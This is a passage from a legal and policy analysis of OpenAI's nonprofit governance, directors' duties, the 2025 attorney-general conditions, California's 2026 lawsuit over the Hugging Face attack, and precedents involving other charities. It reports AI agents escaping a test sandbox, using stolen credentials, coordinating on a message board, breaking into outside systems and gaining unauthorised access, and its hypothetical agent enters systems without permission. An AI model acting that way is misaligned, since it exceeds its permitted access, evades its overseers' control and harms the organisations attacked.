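Zurn also found signs that the directors knew they should have done more. After the second crash, director Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He recalled that another company where he had served began each board meeting with product safety. David Calhoun, then the lead director, falsely told the press that the board had met very quickly after the first crash.

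Zurn quoted Allen's description of an oversight claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, but she let the claim against the directors proceed because the stockholders had shown both a missing safety system and an ignored warning. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers and a separate claim over the retirement package of its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. The directors later settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*. In both *Marchand* and the Boeing case, the courts decided only whether the suit could continue, not whether the directors had broken their duties.

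An AI lab's board can learn from these cases that it must receive regular safety reports that include bad news. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee makes it difficult to argue that the Foundation has no oversight system. A plaintiff would probably have to show that the committee received serious warnings and deliberately ignored them, or that it existed only on paper. The October 2025 conditions therefore give OpenAI's directors some protection against the kind of claim that succeeded against Boeing's board.

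The duty of oversight has two further limits. First, it is clearest where the law already regulates a danger, as with food and airplanes, and many decisions about AI models are risky without being illegal. In 2009 the Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee losses on subprime mortgages, because it did not want to use the duty to punish bad business judgments. Second, the claim belongs to the company and is for the company's losses. Zurn acknowledged that the primary victims of the crashes were the dead and their families, but the suit was about the money Boeing lost. If an AI model hurt the public and still made a profit, stockholders might have little to recover.

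### Directors of nonprofits

Delaware applies much the same rule to the boards of charities. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a case about a family's charitable foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court held that corporate law, not the stricter law of trusts, governs the directors of a charitable corporation. Courts should therefore not second-guess directors' decisions that are valid on their face. The court added that directors have a special duty to advance the charity's goals and protect its assets.

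Section 5231 of California's Corporations Code sets a similar standard. A director of a California charity must act in good faith, in what he or she believes to be its best interests, and with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. A director who does so is not liable even if the decision turns out to defeat the charity's purpose. California is stricter about deals in which a director has a material financial interest, and its attorney general can sue over them. The difference between the two states may not matter much in a dispute under OpenAI's memorandum with Bonta, which uses Delaware's standard.

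In both states, the directors have wide discretion over how to pursue the purpose but cannot replace it with another. A food bank's board can choose between delivering hot meals and handing out groceries, and a court will not ask which feeds more people, but the board cannot close the food bank and open a gym. Most of the trustees in *Holt* had tried to make that kind of change.

For OpenAI, how much deference directors deserve then depends on whether the dispute is about means or purpose. Releasing a model early looks like a choice about means, but giving up the power to appoint OpenAI Group's board would be harder to describe that way. OpenAI's lawyers argued in 2025 that its restructuring was a "continuation and evolution" of the nonprofit. If they are right, the board's decision to restructure deserved deference. Not For Private Gain argued that the original plan to end the nonprofit's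 control abandoned the purpose itself, in which case directors had no discretion to approve it.

### What section 365(b) adds for a PBC

A PBC's directors must balance the interests of its stockholders, the interests of the people it materially affects, and its public benefit. Delaware's legislature chose to limit how closely courts review that balancing, even though it is harder than what an ordinary company's directors must do.

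Under section 365(b) of the corporation law, in Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. When a decision requires balancing competing interests, directors meet their duties to the company and its stockholders if they are informed and disinterested and the decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A plaintiff challenging an informed, disinterested decision must therefore show that it was irrational, not just that the directors struck the wrong balance.

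Under section 365(c), owning company stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions. If directors without a conflict fail to balance, that failure does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the company's certificate provides otherwise. A PBC can therefore free its directors from paying damages for it.

In *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management* (July 2026), the Court of Chancery issued the first written decision on how these duties apply when control of a PBC changes hands. MPower Financing, a student loan company, was running short of cash in early 2025. A special committee of independent directors hired advisers, looked for other offers and then accepted money from two existing lenders. The deal could raise the lenders' stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent, and other stockholders sued.

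If MPower had been an ordinary company, *Revlon* (1986) would have required its directors to seek the best price for stockholders. The court held that this rule does not apply to a PBC, because its directors must also consider other people's interests. The plaintiffs accepted that the committee was independent and objected only to its search for a better price, not to how it weighed the other interests. The court dismissed the case under section 365(b). Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe the section as a statutory business judgment rule. They add that the court left open whether a somewhat stricter test, based on whether the balance was reasonable, could apply to changes of control.

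The ruling helps directors who want to put the mission first. If OpenAI Group's board turned down an offer for the company because the buyer had a poor safety record, stockholders could not rely on *Revlon* to demand the higher price. But the ruling also protects a board that gives the mission very little weight.

### An example: releasing a model over staff objections

Suppose a laboratory has built an agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a customer's computers. In 6 of 200 tests, the agent entered systems it had no permission to use. The safety team asks for six more weeks. The finance team estimates the delay would cost $400 million in revenue. The nine directors read a summary of the tests, question the head of the safety team for an hour, and vote seven to two to release the agent with extra monitoring. A month later it damages the systems of several large customers, and the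 laboratory pays them $900 million. A stockholder with enough shares to bring the claim sues the seven directors who voted for release.

What the stockholder has to prove depends on the rule that governs the decision.

| Rule | What directors may consider | What the plaintiff must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporate law | The company's long-term value to its stockholders, and other interests so far as they contribute to it | Conflict of interest, bad faith, gross negligence or an irrational decision |
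| Section 365(b) | Stockholders' money, the people affected and the public benefit | That the directors were uninformed or had a conflict, or that nobody of sound judgment would have approved |
| Mission-only rule for safety | Only the mission | That this was a safety or security question and that the directors counted something else |

Under ordinary corporate law the suit would almost certainly fail. The directors saw the results and heard the objections, and the law doesn't require a board to follow its employees' advice. An oversight claim would fail too, because the board received the warning and discussed it. The stockholder would have a much better case if the directors had never asked for safety reports and had first heard about the six tests from a newspaper, which would put them in a position similar to that of Boeing's board.

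If the laboratory is a PBC, the stockholder can also argue that the directors ignored the customers and the public. When the minutes contain four pages on revenue and nothing about who might get hurt, the stockholder could say that the board did not inform itself about two of the three interests it had to balance. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record their consideration of each interest in the minutes, which would defeat this argument with little effort. In this example, the hour with the head of safety would probably be enough. Section 365(b) would also have protected the directors if they had waited six weeks and lost the $400 million.

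The mission-only rule, which OpenAI accepted in October 2025, requires a different kind of evidence, namely that a director counted the stockholders' interests in a safety decision, which the rule forbids. A message in which a director wrote, "I'm worried about this, but we can't miss the quarter," would help the stockholder a great deal. Directors can reasonably disagree about risk, so showing that the risk was too high does not help. If the breach was deliberate, it would probably amount to bad faith, and a charter provision against damages might not protect the director.

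Few directors would write such a message. A more careful director would say that the $400 million serves the mission because it pays for safety research and keeps the laboratory ahead of less responsible rivals. OpenAI made a very similar argument for its recapitalization. If a court accepted this argument, the mission-only rule would restrain directors very little. Otherwise, directors would have to ignore a figure they had all seen, and a judge would have to work out whether they had done so. OpenAI could make the rule easier to apply by keeping revenue estimates out of the papers for safety decisions.

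Investors might also attack the rule itself. Section 365(a) requires the directors of every PBC to balance the three interests, and an investor who lost money on a delayed release could argue that a charter cannot require them to ignore one of the three. The directors would answer that the legislature let each company decide how to weigh the interests. A court would probably be reluctant to strike down a term that two attorneys general had demanded and that OpenAI's investors knew about, but the question is unsettled. It is also unclear whether section 365(b) protects a decision under the mission-only rule, because that section covers decisions that involve balancing. If it does not, the ordinary business judgment rule would still apply to the directors' view of the risk.

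### Does OpenAI's board deserve deference?

All these protections assume that the directors are informed and have no conflicts of interest. Critics, including scholars of law and corporate governance who signed Not For Private Gain's first letter, doubt that this is true of OpenAI's directors, because its boards overlap and some directors have business ties. In May 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition told Bonta that evidence from Musk's trial showed "potential governance failures" (Economic Security Project's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026)).

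The critics' best evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Altman, nearly all employees took his side, and he returned within days. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the nonprofit had "emerged stronger than ever" from the episode. One can also conclude that OpenAI directors who make an unpopular decision may not be able to carry it out. A board in that position might approve a release because employees and investors expected it, and the decision would still look independent in the minutes.

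*Marchand* also supports the critics on this point. A Blue Bell director had once voted against the chief executive, whose family had helped raise money for a college building named after the director. The court still doubted that the director could fairly decide whether to sue the chief executive. *Delaware Supreme Court Addresses Independence of Directors* (2019) explains that a director may be willing to outvote a close friend but not to sue him. Similarly, an OpenAI director could be independent enough to question Altman about a budget but not to stop a release on which Altman had staked the company's reputation.

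Defenders can reasonably reply that the law already makes deference conditional. If a plaintiff shows that most directors had a conflict, the presumption in the directors' favor falls away. The critics' complaints therefore give a judge reason to look closely at a particular decision, but don't justify abandoning the rule. Lawsuits would also have done nothing about the pressure in 2023, which came from employees who were free to leave. Appointing independent directors is a more direct remedy for a board that lacks independence, and the October 2025 conditions require a little of this.

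The reply is less convincing about evidence, because the plaintiff has to find the proof. Boeing's stockholders obtained more than 44,000 internal documents before they sued, under a Delaware law that lets stockholders inspect company records. In 2025, Senate Bill 21 narrowed that right, largely to formal records such as minutes and board papers. The emails that helped the case against Boeing's directors would be harder to get today, and board minutes rarely show that directors had a conflict. Bonta can avoid this obstacle by investigating a charity before he sues.

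## Have the October 2025 conditions worked?

Less than a year after signing the memorandum, Bonta was investigating OpenAI again, this time over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. He sued the company on November 16. By then OpenAI had met the most visible of the October 2025 conditions, and the Foundation still controlled the company. But the conditions had not prevented the attack, and Bonta's suit relies on laws that apply to any business in California.

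### How far OpenAI has complied

The memorandum gave OpenAI until October 28, 2026 to have a second Foundation director with no seat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI met this condition seven weeks early, on September 9, when it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Until then, Zico Kolter had been the only director serving the Foundation alone.

Clause 14 of the memorandum refers to a current Foundation director, which suggests that someone already on both boards would give up the company seat. OpenAI instead recruited a newcomer, Christiano, and left the other directors in place. Read strictly, that could be a breach. But the clause was meant to produce a second director who owes no duty to the company's stockholders, and Christiano fits that purpose at least as well as someone who had just left the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first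 year, also accepts that his appointment met the requirement.

The overlap between the boards has hardly changed. In July 2026 OpenAI put two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, on both boards. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors now also sit on the company's board, compared with seven of eight at closing. If the other two, Christiano and Kolter, wanted the Foundation to overrule the company, they would have to persuade at least four of those nine to vote against their own board. The critics concluded that OpenAI had met "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". That is fair, although Jennings and Bonta set the minimum so low.

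Other conditions, such as the quarterly meetings between OpenAI's senior staff and Bonta's office, are harder to check because they are carried out in private. Bonta reportedly said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026), so the two sides were probably talking soon after the July attack.

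The meetings seem to have been less useful for uncovering problems that were not already public. In his complaint, Bonta wrote that OpenAI had "recently admitted" losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. If OpenAI had described those incidents at the quarterly meetings as they happened, he would have known about many of them much earlier. OpenAI may itself have learned of some of them late, since it broadly reviewed its models' activity after July.

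None of the changes that require 21 days' notice to Bonta, such as a change of control or mission, appears to have happened, so the notice rule has not really been tested. The first test may come with the stock market listing that OpenAI hopes to be ready for in 2027, if new investors ask for a say over the board.

OpenAI does not have to publish the decisions of the Safety and Security Committee either, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has rejected a release, approved one with changes, or approved everything it received. OpenAI announced on September 25, 2026 that it was pausing the training of its most capable models, and ended the pause on October 1, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The pause shows that OpenAI will interrupt its work over safety. But managers can pause training without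 an order from the committee, so the pause isn't good evidence that the committee has used its power.

The annual report on the mission is public, but OpenAI only has to report on progress. It could probably do that by describing new medical uses of ChatGPT without mentioning any security incidents.

The *Report Card* also complains that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams, most recently its Preparedness team, shortly before the Hugging Face attack. Two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, disbanded in 2024, before the conditions existed. The later losses are more relevant, but none of the memorandum's 28 clauses requires OpenAI to keep a particular team. The Foundation could respond by building its own safety staff with the help of clause 13, which entitles it to free use of OpenAI's models and employees' time.

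### The letters from EyesOnOpenAI

In May 2026, while Musk's suit was on trial, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to reopen his agreement with OpenAI. In an announcement published by Economic Security Project, the coalition argued from the trial evidence that OpenAI's leaders had judged its structure by what they stood to gain. It also questioned whether Microsoft had picked OpenAI's board, citing text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives.

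The coalition asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the charity's assets before OpenAI sells stock to the public, and for the charity to then receive whatever it was owed. It also wanted him to check whether the Foundation was keeping its promises in the memorandum and whether those promises were enough to prevent conflicts of interest.

Orson Aguilar, who leads LatinoProsperity, a member of the coalition, said the evidence increasingly suggested that OpenAI had "withheld important facts" while seeking Bonta's approval. The omission of a material fact could release Bonta from his promise not to oppose the recapitalization, but he would have to identify the fact and show that it mattered to the deal. Messages about choosing the directors who approved the recapitalization would help him much more than messages about the November 2023 crisis, which was already public.

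The coalition's most specific allegation concerns Cerebras, which makes AI chips. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras. Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned Cerebras stock, according to the *Report Card*. Cerebras disclosed the ties in its filing with federal regulators for its stock market listing. In a letter to Bonta, which ArcaMax quotes, the coalition called the ties "evidence of self-dealing" and argued that the holdings triggered both OpenAI's disclosure policy and section 5233 of California's Corporations Code.

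Section 5233 covers deals between a charity and a business in which one of the charity's directors has a material financial interest. The charity can defend such a deal by showing that it was fair, that the other directors approved it knowing about the interest, and that they had reasonably looked for better terms. Suppose a food bank buys trucks from a dealer who sits on its board. The food bank can defend the purchase if the other directors knew about his business, compared prices elsewhere and found that his were the best.

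The section may be difficult to use against OpenAI. It was written for charities formed in California, although Judge Gonzalez Rogers applied a neighboring section to OpenAI in Musk's case. The company or one of its subsidiaries, not the Foundation, probably bought the chips. And Brockman is an officer, not a director. Delaware's duty of loyalty, which the memorandum adopts, would be a firmer basis for a claim about Altman and D'Angelo.

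Owning the stock doesn't prove that either man did anything wrong. OpenAI needs enormous numbers of chips and buys them from several suppliers. The two directors may also have disclosed their interests and stayed out of the decision. Bonta could find out whether they did by demanding the minutes of the meeting where the contract was approved. The memorandum also requires the company to have a conflict-of-interest policy, so he has two grounds for asking.

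Besides Cerebras, the *Report Card* cites Helion Energy, a fusion power company in which Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion. OpenAI has discussed buying electricity from it. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, also runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. A US House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public.

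Bonta's public actions later in 2026, an investigation and a lawsuit, were about hacking. They did not address the coalition's requests, and neither one revalued the charity's assets or changed the board.

### Why the conditions did not prevent the Hugging Face attack

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

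The October 2025 conditions were a poor fit for this kind of accident. The committee's best-known power is to stop a release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions that OpenAI had not released. The committee can also demand safety measures, so it could have insisted on better monitoring of tests, but only if it had known that the monitoring was weak.

Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions the most important of the 20 concessions the two states obtained. But the rule applies to directors, and engineers usually set up test environments. Suppose an engineering manager runs 1,000 agents over a weekend with little monitoring because the team is behind schedule. The rule bars directors from putting speed ahead of safety in this way, but it does not cover the manager. If the board never discussed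 the test, there is no directors' decision to challenge.

Even a director who broke the rule might not have breached the memorandum. Clause 8 requires OpenAI Group to put the rule in its charter. If the rule were in the charter and a director ignored it, the director would have broken the charter and probably the duty of loyalty. The Foundation, as a stockholder, would be the natural party to complain, but its board overlaps with the company's. An attorney general would more likely have to argue that the Foundation's directors had breached their own duties by failing to act.

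The requirement to keep the attorney general informed could not have helped with the attack itself, because OpenAI did not know about it, but it could have helped with earlier warnings. Bonta alleges in the complaint that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. In June OpenAI's models also allegedly took non-public data from Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Whether OpenAI knew about such incidents in June will matter a great deal for the suit and for judging how openly it dealt with Bonta's office.

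### California's investigation and lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and announced it the next day. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* described it as part of a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company would provide information about the attack and what it had done since.

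The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI complied with the subpoena. Bonta alleges that it "failed to substantially comply" and sent his office public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). He sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena, a short time for a large company to collect its internal records. But he did not need all of them to sue, because much of his case draws on OpenAI's own disclosures.

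The California Attorney General's Office filed its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others whom the state can name later. California did not name Altman, whereas Florida did when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June.

Bonta makes these main allegations:

- About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, taking roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days.
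- OpenAI removes the safeguards of its public products while it trains and tests its models, although it knows the models can be destructive and deceptive.
- It told the public that it tested models under strict control, but did not carry out the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework calls for.
- Its agents broke into databases of software code, websites and a foreign government's health records, and gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems.
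- It lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing.

The last allegation has received the most attention and needs the most care. OpenAI supplied the figure, so it can hardly dispute it. But losing control of an agent can mean anything from the agent opening a web page it should not have reached to it stealing a password. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office went further, calling the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The court will need to know what happened in each case before it can infer much about the danger from the total.

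Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations, test its models safely, give up profits from the conduct, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalties could depend more on how the court counts violations than on the number of incidents. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted each person who received a misleading safety promise, a million people would bring the total to $2.5 billion for each defendant.

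Pusateri answered that Bonta seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. KPBS confirms part of this defense, reporting that Anthropic and Meta have also said their AI systems hacked into places they should not have.

The comparison with other laboratories may help OpenAI show that its testing was no worse than normal for the industry. It helps less against the charge of misleading the public, because a company that promises strict monitoring is held to that promise. OpenAI has also admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

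Bonta has continued to press the case in public, writing in his November 22 newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court has yet ruled on any of his allegations.

### Why Bonta used consumer and nuisance law

In 2025 Bonta and Jennings had told OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to deploy its products safely. Bonta could have based his lawsuit on that argument, but he instead brought one claim under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance.

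The complaint's opening describes OpenAI as it would any other company. Its first eight paragraphs, which outline the case, call OpenAI "a leading artificial intelligence business" and don't mention the memorandum, the mission or the Foundation's charitable status. Elizabeth Kim, who signed the memorandum for the state, is not among the lawyers listed on the title page.

The table compares the two claims with the routes that Bonta did not use.

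| Route | What the state must prove | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | An injunction, the return of money, and a penalty for each violation |
| Public nuisance | Unreasonable harm or interference affecting a considerable number of people | An order to end the nuisance |
| Charity law | That the Foundation's directors breached their duties, judged by Delaware's standard | Removal of directors and recovery of charitable funds |
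| The memorandum | That OpenAI broke a particular clause | An order to keep the promise |

The Unfair Competition Law gives an attorney general a large advantage. He has to prove only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that a customer relied on it or lost money because of it. He also does not have to show what OpenAI's directors knew, so the deference that protects directors does not apply.

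It also turns a voluntary safety policy into something close to a legal duty. No law made OpenAI promise continuous monitoring in its Preparedness Framework, but once it had told the public about the policy, Bonta could argue that failing to follow it was deceptive. A laboratory could avoid this risk by promising less, which would be bad for safety if many did so.

The nuisance claim is less certain. OpenAI could argue that its agents attacked particular organizations and did not harm the community as a whole. Bonta answers that a future incident could put anything connected to the internet at risk. He also argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK. But most of the harm he describes, such as attacks on hospitals and power grids, has not happened. A court may act against a serious risk before anyone dies from it, but it will want good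 evidence that the risk continues despite OpenAI's new safeguards.

Charity law would have been harder to apply. Bonta would have needed to connect a failure in a test environment to a decision by the Foundation's directors, or show that they knew about the danger and ignored it. OpenAI has probably not given him the internal records that could prove this.

He can also apply consumer law to other companies. He said in September that he was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Anthropic made no similar agreement with him, so a legal theory based on OpenAI's memorandum would not work against Anthropic.

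The drawback is that the suit does not address whether OpenAI is keeping to its mission. Bonta could win every point without changing the Foundation's board, the safety committee or the price of the recapitalization. An order to test models safely would protect the public, but a court might give the same order to a laboratory with no public mission.

Suing the Foundation also poses a problem because Bonta supervises its assets on the public's behalf, and any penalty it paid would come from money that the law dedicates to charity. A penalty on OpenAI Group would cost the Foundation too, because it owns part of the company. Bonta could reduce the problem by seeking most of the money from OpenAI Group and asking the Foundation mainly for changes in how it supervises safety.

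The suit might still lead to a charity case. If it continues, the state will be able to demand internal documents and question witnesses. If board papers and minutes showed, for example, that OpenAI Group's directors rejected better monitoring because delaying a model by two months would reduce revenue, that would be strong evidence that they had broken the mission-only rule. If the Foundation's directors knew about the decision and did nothing, Bonta would also have some of the evidence he needed for a case against them.

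Bonta's agreement with OpenAI reserves all of his powers, so it would not prevent him from acting. He has sued in the court named in the memorandum for disputes, so he could probably ask for permission to add a claim under the memorandum to that case.

### Other states and Delaware

Other attorneys general have used similar laws against OpenAI. Florida sued on June 1, 2026, over the safety of ChatGPT. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint contains ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, fraud and public nuisance. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure. The Attorney General's Office relies on its authority to enforce the state's unfair practices law in the public interest and also names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant.

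In October a bipartisan group of eight states sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. These cases concern some of the dangers that Jennings and Bonta raised with OpenAI in 2025, when they tied child safety to its charitable mission. The eight states can sue without that connection, whether OpenAI is a charity, a PBC or an ordinary company, because their own residents use ChatGPT.

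A separate group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to demand more information. Pennsylvania joined the group, according to its Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer protection law, also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14.

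These actions may push OpenAI harder than the October 2025 conditions have, because several courts could each order it to change a product. But those orders could conflict, and none of these states has any say over who sits on the Foundation's board.

Delaware's attorney general does have a role there, because she can act for the charity's beneficiaries. Jennings said in 2025 that she would sue if she had to, but she had not sued over the hacking by mid-November 2026, judging by Reuters' description of California's case as the first by a state over the attacks (in Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). She may have little reason to bring the same case. Her office would add more by examining what the Foundation's directors knew about OpenAI's testing and whether the Safety and Security Committee asked for better monitoring. Those questions concern directors'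 duties under Delaware law, which a court does not need to address to decide Bonta's two claims.

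## How attorneys general have policed other large charities

Jennings and Bonta have supervised OpenAI's new structure for only a year, too short a time to judge whether they will stand up to a rich charity with powerful leaders. Officials in other states have dealt with such charities for decades. They have removed trustees, stopped the sale of a famous company and won billions of dollars for charity, but they often acted late, after newspapers, parents or another agency had exposed the problem.

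### Health insurers that became businesses

The closest precedents for OpenAI's recapitalization involve Blue Cross plans, nonprofit health insurers that began turning into for-profit companies in the 1990s. In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its private insurance business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. State regulators approved the change without requiring any payment to charity, according to Consumer Reports' *Some Examples of Decisions by Courts and Regulators* (2013).

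California law required a nonprofit that became a business to give charity the full value of its assets. Blue Cross argued that it had not fully converted and that the law therefore did not apply. In 2025, OpenAI similarly told Bonta that its nonprofit was not converting.

In 1994 the state's Department of Corporations decided that the Blue Cross deal had failed to protect the charity's assets after all. Blue Cross offered about $100 million, and after more negotiation agreed to hand over assets worth $3.2 billion. Gary Mendoza, the corporations commissioner, approved the plan on September 7, 1995. Judith Bell, who now helps lead EyesOnOpenAI, was then at Consumers Union, a consumer group that had campaigned against the insurer's earlier offers. In the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Proposal to Create $3.2-Billion Foundation Gets State OK* (1995), she said that the affair had "started with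 Blue Cross saying they owed nothing".

Mendoza had an advantage that Bonta lacks, because he could have blocked WellPoint's proposed $1.89 billion merger with another health company. Few people expected him to, but he had to settle the Blue Cross question before he approved the merger. OpenAI's planned stock market listing could give Bonta a similar opportunity to reopen the price of the recapitalization, but the listing does not need his approval.

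The money went to two foundations that still exist. One, The California Endowment, has more than $3 billion in assets. The public received the full value of the old charity but gave up any say in how the insurer treated its customers. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, kept control of the company and received about a quarter of its stock.

Other states had similar disputes, which Consumer Reports summarizes. The table shows five of them.

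| State | First decision | What happened next | Paid to charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Regulators approved a conversion with no payment | Nine consumer groups sued in 1997 | $70–80 million (1998) |
| Kansas | The insurer dropped a merger after two attorneys general questioned it | The insurer sued the Kansas attorney general, and a court ruled that it held charitable assets | $75 million (2000) |
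| Kentucky | Regulators approved a merger in 1993 with no payment | The attorney general sued in 1997 | $45 million (1999) |
| New Jersey | The attorney general said the insurer had charitable obligations | The insurer sued, lost and gave up its plan to convert | None |
| Ohio | Regulators approved a merger in 1995 with no payment | The attorney general opened an investigation in 1996 | $28 million (1999) |

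Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, wanted these payments, so its list may leave out states where nobody recovered anything. The cases still show that a state can correct a bad approval several years later. In Kentucky and Ohio, the attorney general corrected the insurance department's decision, whereas Bonta would have to correct his own. He has also promised not to oppose the recapitalization unless OpenAI withheld something material.

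WellPoint applied in Maryland in January 2002 to convert CareFirst, a nonprofit Blue Cross plan, into a for-profit company and buy it for $1.37 billion. The state's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, held public hearings, took sworn testimony and hired experts. He rejected the application on March 5, 2003.

Larsen thought the price was too low. Maryland's legislature cited independent valuations of $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion. CareFirst's board had agreed to the sale without commissioning an independent valuation, according to the *Legislative Report of the Maryland Insurance Administration* (Redmer, 2003). Larsen also found that CareFirst's managers had insisted on large bonuses and permanent jobs in the merged company, and that enriching them was a key motive for the conversion. He said the board had "completely failed to recognize the mission of CareFirst as a nonprofit company",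 as quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Maryland Rejects CareFirst-WellPoint Deal* (2003). WellPoint did not appeal.

The legislature then went further than any state has gone with OpenAI. In May 2003 it wrote CareFirst's mission into law, starting with affordable and accessible insurance. It also banned any conversion for five years and required CareFirst to replace all twelve directors who represented its Maryland business. The national association that owns the Blue Cross name claimed the law ended CareFirst's right to use the name. Maryland's attorney general, Joseph Curran, sued the association as soon as the governor signed the law, and the parties settled two weeks later. The state gave up the commissioner's power to approve executive pay guidelines in advance so that CareFirst could keep the name.

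Five years later CareFirst proposed to pay its departing chief executive, William Jews, nearly $18 million. A later commissioner, Ralph Tyler, used the 2003 law to cut the payment to about $9 million (Maryland Insurance Administration, *Insurance Commissioner Reduces Termination Payment to Former CareFirst CEO by 50%*, 2008). Tyler also found that the board had "failed to restrain the CEO's compensation" even after the law passed (American Medical News, 2008). Larsen's decision had kept CareFirst a nonprofit, but the board kept overpaying its chief executive until another official intervened.

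### Hawaii's Bishop Estate

Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, who died in 1884, left most of her land to pay for the education of children in Hawaii. By 1998 the charity, known as the Bishop Estate, was worth about $10 billion by one estimate and owned a tenth of Goldman Sachs. Its five trustees each paid themselves about $900,000 a year, according to *Overview of the Bishop Estate Controversy* (1998).

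The trustees had powerful connections. The justices of Hawaii's Supreme Court chose them, and the trustees included a former president of the state Senate and a former speaker of the House. The estate paid a $4,000 monthly retainer to the chairman of the committee that had held up a bill to limit the trustees' fees.

For many years the people who were supposed to supervise the estate did little. Gladys Brandt, a former principal at the estate's Kamehameha Schools, and Samuel King, a federal judge, later helped start the campaign against the trustees. Brandt, King and colleagues (1999) wrote in *Renewed Trust* that a "succession of probate judges, masters and attorneys general failed as watchdogs". A master is an expert whom a court appoints to check a trust's accounts.

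The change began in 1997, when students, parents and alumni protested against trustee Lokelani Lindsey's treatment of teachers and staff. That August, Brandt, King and three others published the essay "Broken Trust" in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin, after the city's other daily paper had delayed it for weeks. Three days later Governor Ben Cayetano called for an investigation, and Attorney General Margery Bronster began one.

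The trustees resisted by withholding information. The court's master, Colbert Matsumoto, compared getting facts from them to getting them from the CIA. He found that they had quietly moved $350 million of income into the estate's investments, although the princess's will required them to spend income on the schools. They were also using the charity's money to pay a law firm nearly $100,000 a month for work that Bronster believed protected them personally. Brandt and colleagues credited Matsumoto with "by far the greatest role" in the reforms and praised Bronster's independence.

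Bronster asked the probate court in September 1998 to remove trustees, at first temporarily while the main case went on. On April 28, 1999, while the judge was still hearing evidence on the request for temporary removal, the state Senate voted 14 to 11 against confirming Bronster for another term, which removed the official leading the case. Cayetano said that senators had made a deal (Honolulu Star-Bulletin, 1999). Richard Wong, the estate's chairman, denied lobbying against her (Daysog, 1999, *Trustees deny influence on Senate*). Matsuura, a senator who voted against her, blamed inefficiency and inaction in her office (Matsuura, 1999, *A senator's vote against Bronster*).

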